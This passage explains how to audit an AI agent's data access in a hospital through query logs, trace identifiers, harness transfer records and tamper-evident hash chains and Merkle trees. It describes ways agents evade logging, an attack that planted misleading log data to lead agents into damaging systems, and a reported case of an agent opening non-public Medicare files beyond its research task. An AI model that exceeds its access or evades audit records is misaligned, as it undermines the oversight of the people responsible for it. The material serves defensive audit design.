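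The router can log each read by writing a short record before it sends the answer and completing the record afterwards. Logging only afterwards means that a crash in between leaves a disclosure with no record, while logging only beforehand means that the log includes answers that never arrived. The router also has to refuse reads whenever the log is full or unreachable. Otherwise, someone could flood the log with junk requests and then read data unrecorded.

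### Reads inside a database

PostgreSQL needs an extension, such as the open-source pgAudit, to log reads in useful detail. To use pgAudit, an administrator creates a role that nobody logs in with and gives it permission to read `admissions`. pgAudit then logs every query that reads that table, with the query's text, the type of operation and the table's name. PostgreSQL can add the time and the login, and another setting adds the number of rows.

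pgAudit doesn't store the rows themselves, so its log is mostly evidence about requests. It also identifies the database login, and if every task uses `maintenance_agent`, the contractor's name is missing. The hospital's gateway can put the user and the trace identifier in a comment on each query, which then goes into the log with the rest of the text.

It is possible to recover the answers later from query text and old versions of the data. Agrawal and colleagues worked out how in *Auditing Compliance with a Hippocratic Database* (2004). Hippocratic databases attach a purpose and the person's consent to data and enforce them at each access, and Lahjouji and Colaco describe them as the first proposal to build those principles into the data system itself. The audit works like this:

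1. The database logs the text, time, user and purpose of every query. Whenever a row changes, it also saves the old version with a timestamp.
2. An auditor describes the protected data, such as the diagnosis in p81's row, and a period, such as January to March.
3. The software discards queries outside the period and queries that never use the diagnosis column, either in the answer or in a filter.
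4. For each remaining query, it reconstructs the table as it was at the time.
5. It flags the query if removing p81's row would have changed the answer.

If D is the table at the time of query Q and r is p81's row, the test at step 5 is

Q(D) ≠ Q(D without r)

This keeps everyday logging light, since the heavy computation happens only when someone asks. But the hospital has to keep old versions of patient data. The method also can't reproduce a search ranking or a noisy count, unless the database saved the noise.

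The tuberculosis counts show that testing each query separately can miss disclosures. If p81 is the patient in room 12 and has tuberculosis, removing p81's row changes the ward's count from 6 to 5, so the audit flags that query. It doesn't flag the count that excludes room 12, because p81 was never in it, even though the agent learned p81's diagnosis by comparing the two counts. The test can also miss a query that reveals a patient doesn't have a disease. If p81 has a broken leg instead, a count of tuberculosis patients in room 12 returns 0 with or without p81's row, and the agent still learns that p81 doesn't have tuberculosis. An auditor should start with a flagged query, then read everything else the same user received.

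### A shared identifier

To see everything recorded for one task, the auditor has to match records from the router, the database and the manual search. The auditor can't match them by timestamp alone, because clocks differ and several tasks run at once.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for following requests through software, gives each trace an identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits. Each step in the trace, called a span, has its own shorter identifier and normally records the identifier of the step that caused it. Programs pass the trace and span identifiers over HTTP in the `traceparent` header. If the hospital's sources all store the trace identifier, one search finds the temperature reading, the ward count and the manual passages that went into a repair plan, and the span identifiers show which step led to which.

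Developers usually install tracing to find slow or broken steps, so many systems keep only a sample of traces. If the hospital keeps one trace in ten, it will probably have no trace of the read that p81 asks about, so audit records need to be exempt from sampling. The software that starts the task should also create the identifier, because an agent that could choose its own could record a strange query under somebody else's task.

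A trace normally ends with its task. If the facilities manager asks for one tuberculosis count on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the two requests have different traces, and only the `user` field connects them.

### Following data inside the agent

A data source's log shows what the source returned, which may differ from what reached the model. A gateway may have removed a field, or the agent's software may have truncated a long result. A database log also records at most the agent's queries and their results, so it misses what the agent passes to other tools, sends to other agents or writes to memory.

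Shah and Kathrotia propose writing a record whenever the software around the model, which they call the harness, moves data from one place to another. In the hospital, their transfers would look like this:

| Transfer | Example | What the record keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent reads a repair report | Source, trust and sensitivity labels, hash of the content, the tool call that fetched it |
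| Memory write or consolidation | The software saves or merges facts about room 12 | Which content they came from, how far to trust them |
| Context assembly | The software loads a saved fact into a new prompt | Hashes of the facts and instructions loaded |
| Compaction | The software shortens a long session | What it kept and dropped, and where the full transcript is |
| Delegation | The agent starts a sub-agent | The task, data and permissions passed on, and the result |
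| Action | The agent orders a part | Arguments, their origins, the approval and how often the agent has used it |
| Rollback | The software undoes a failed task | The saved versions it restored, and effects it couldn't undo |

Suppose p81's name appears in a parts order in March. A log of tool calls shows little beyond the order itself. With these records, an auditor can trace the name from the order to a fact loaded into the prompt, then to the day in January when the agent saved that fact, and then to the repair report it came from.

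To test the idea, Shah and Kathrotia built the records into a small program and ran it on 240 multi-step tasks. Half of the tasks contained a deliberate fault, such as a hidden instruction or an approval that the agent reused after a rollback.

| Records available | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's spans for AI systems | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
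| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry spans caused false alarms because they don't include lasting records of approvals, so legitimate privileged actions looked suspicious.

I doubt the 98.3% figure would hold up in a real hospital. The same people chose the faults, designed the records to catch them and set up the competing logs, and they say that live systems need broader testing. The results from removing fields are more informative. Without the fields that link each piece of content to its source, the software identified the faulty step in only 48.3% of cases, the largest drop from removing any group of fields. A hospital that can implement only part of the scheme should start with those links.

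Keeping these records adds little overhead, at least for text. Most records took 12 to 22 microseconds to write, and compaction took 82. A task with a thousand transfers needs about half a megabyte. For agents that work from screenshots, archiving the images for a thousand transfers takes hundreds of megabytes or more.

### Detecting changes to the log

Someone who misuses an agent may also try to edit its log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. If rᵢ is record i and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the log stores

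hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Changing a record from 12 January changes its hash and every later one, but an intruder who controls the log can recompute them all. So the hospital has to send the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach, perhaps to an outside auditor every hour. Changing anything older than an hour will then produce a mismatch with the hash sent out.

A chain is clumsy for proving that one record is in the log. The hospital would have to give p81 every later record as well, half a million of them on average in a log of a million, with other patients' data inside. A Merkle tree avoids this. With four records, it works as follows:

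1. Hash each record to get a, b, c and d.
2. Hash them in pairs to get p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, d).
3. Hash the pairs together to get the root, H(p, q), and publish it.

To prove that the record whose hash is c is in the log, the hospital provides the record and the hashes d and p. Anyone can then compute c, q and the root, and check that the root matches the published one. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

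Shah and Kathrotia describe the Agent Flight Recorder, which combines chains with Merkle trees and can publish the trees' roots on a public ledger. In tests on synthetic workloads, it detected edited, deleted and reordered records and added about 48 microseconds to each event.

Neither structure shows that every read was logged. An intact chain of 999 records looks the same whether the agent made 999 reads or 1,000. If the agent can also reach the database through an unlogged route, those reads leave no gap in the log. Shah and Kathrotia list such routes among the problems they haven't solved.

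The hospital can get some evidence that the log is complete by making test reads with the agent's credential and checking that each one appears. If all 300 of 300 test reads appear, the log is probably missing fewer than 1% of reads on that route. Comparing the router's own count of replies with the number in the log would also help. Neither check covers a route that the hospital has overlooked.

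### The log is patient data too

A query that filters on tuberculosis and leaves out room 12 is sensitive even without its answer, as is a refused request for `north/ward3/patients/p81/dialysis/flow`. Worse, the log links the rota, the tickets and the counts under one trace identifier, the combination the hospital tried to keep away from its agents. Anyone who can search the whole log can work out that Lee is in room 12.

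Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes and keeping full text in a separate store with its own access rules or encryption. Most staff who maintain the system could then see that a task read six items and passed its checks, without seeing the items. Only someone answering a question like p81's would need the full text, and the log should record that access too.

The hospital should also be careful about letting an agent read the logs, because log entries contain text that outsiders wrote. Shah and Kathrotia cite an attack in which crafted requests planted misleading log data that led agents to damage the systems they managed.

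The hospital eventually has to delete old records, but deleting a record from a hash chain breaks the chain. If the chain contains only keyed hashes and the text is stored elsewhere, the hospital can delete p81's text and the key for its hashes, and the rest of the chain can still be verified. Shah and Kathrotia add that any part of a session that went into the agent's memory has to be kept for as long as the memory exists. Otherwise, nobody can trace the memory to its source.

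### How well organizations keep track

Delinea, which sells identity security products, surveyed IT and security leaders in 2026 about their AI tools and agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports these results:

- About 51% of organizations check AI access against policy in real time.
- Fewer than one in five detected the latest case of access outside an agent's intended scope as it happened, and many took a day or longer.
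- 42% have no automatic way to remove an agent's access when its session ends.
- 36% of IT respondents can always trace access to sensitive data back to the person who authorized it.

The company behind the survey sells a remedy, so it benefits from results that make the problem look serious, and Help Net Security doesn't give the sample size. The survey also found that 99.7% of leaders had a formal policy on AI data access, which is so high that the respondents may not be representative. Still, leaders have little reason to exaggerate their own failures, so the figures on late detection and traceability are plausible.

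A case from Australia is better documented. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and messages that the government released in November.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, which had been asked to research medical spending, accesses the files |
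| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident, after a review of billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |

OpenAI took 54 days to find the access and another 29 to report it. It attributed the reporting delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

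OpenAI evidently had records good enough to find the incident, but nobody had looked at them in time. The portal's owner did not detect it any sooner. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the access.

The damage seems to have been small. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. That finding is more reassuring if the logs show what the server returned, and not only what the agent asked for.

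OpenAI has since told a parliamentary committee that it monitors test runs in real time, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. It said this allowed it to report another improper access to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). This is the company's own account, but 48 hours is a large improvement on 83 days.

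### Legal duties to keep and report records

When the Medicare incident happened, OpenAI could decide whether to tell anyone. On 10 November the Australian government accepted a review's recommendations, including mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government also plans a regulator that can impose penalties. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027.

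The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers of these systems, and the organizations that use them, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different. These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

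An agent that reads thermostats and plans drilling probably isn't high-risk, but it might be if the hospital used it to assign work to staff based on their behaviour. Even for high-risk systems, the Act mostly describes what logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation, and doesn't generally require them to contain the data returned. A log could therefore comply with the Act but lack the data needed to answer p81's question. Six months is also a short time for a hospital to keep logs. If p81 asked in September instead of March, the record from 12 January could lawfully have been deleted, unless health-records law or hospital policy required keeping it longer.
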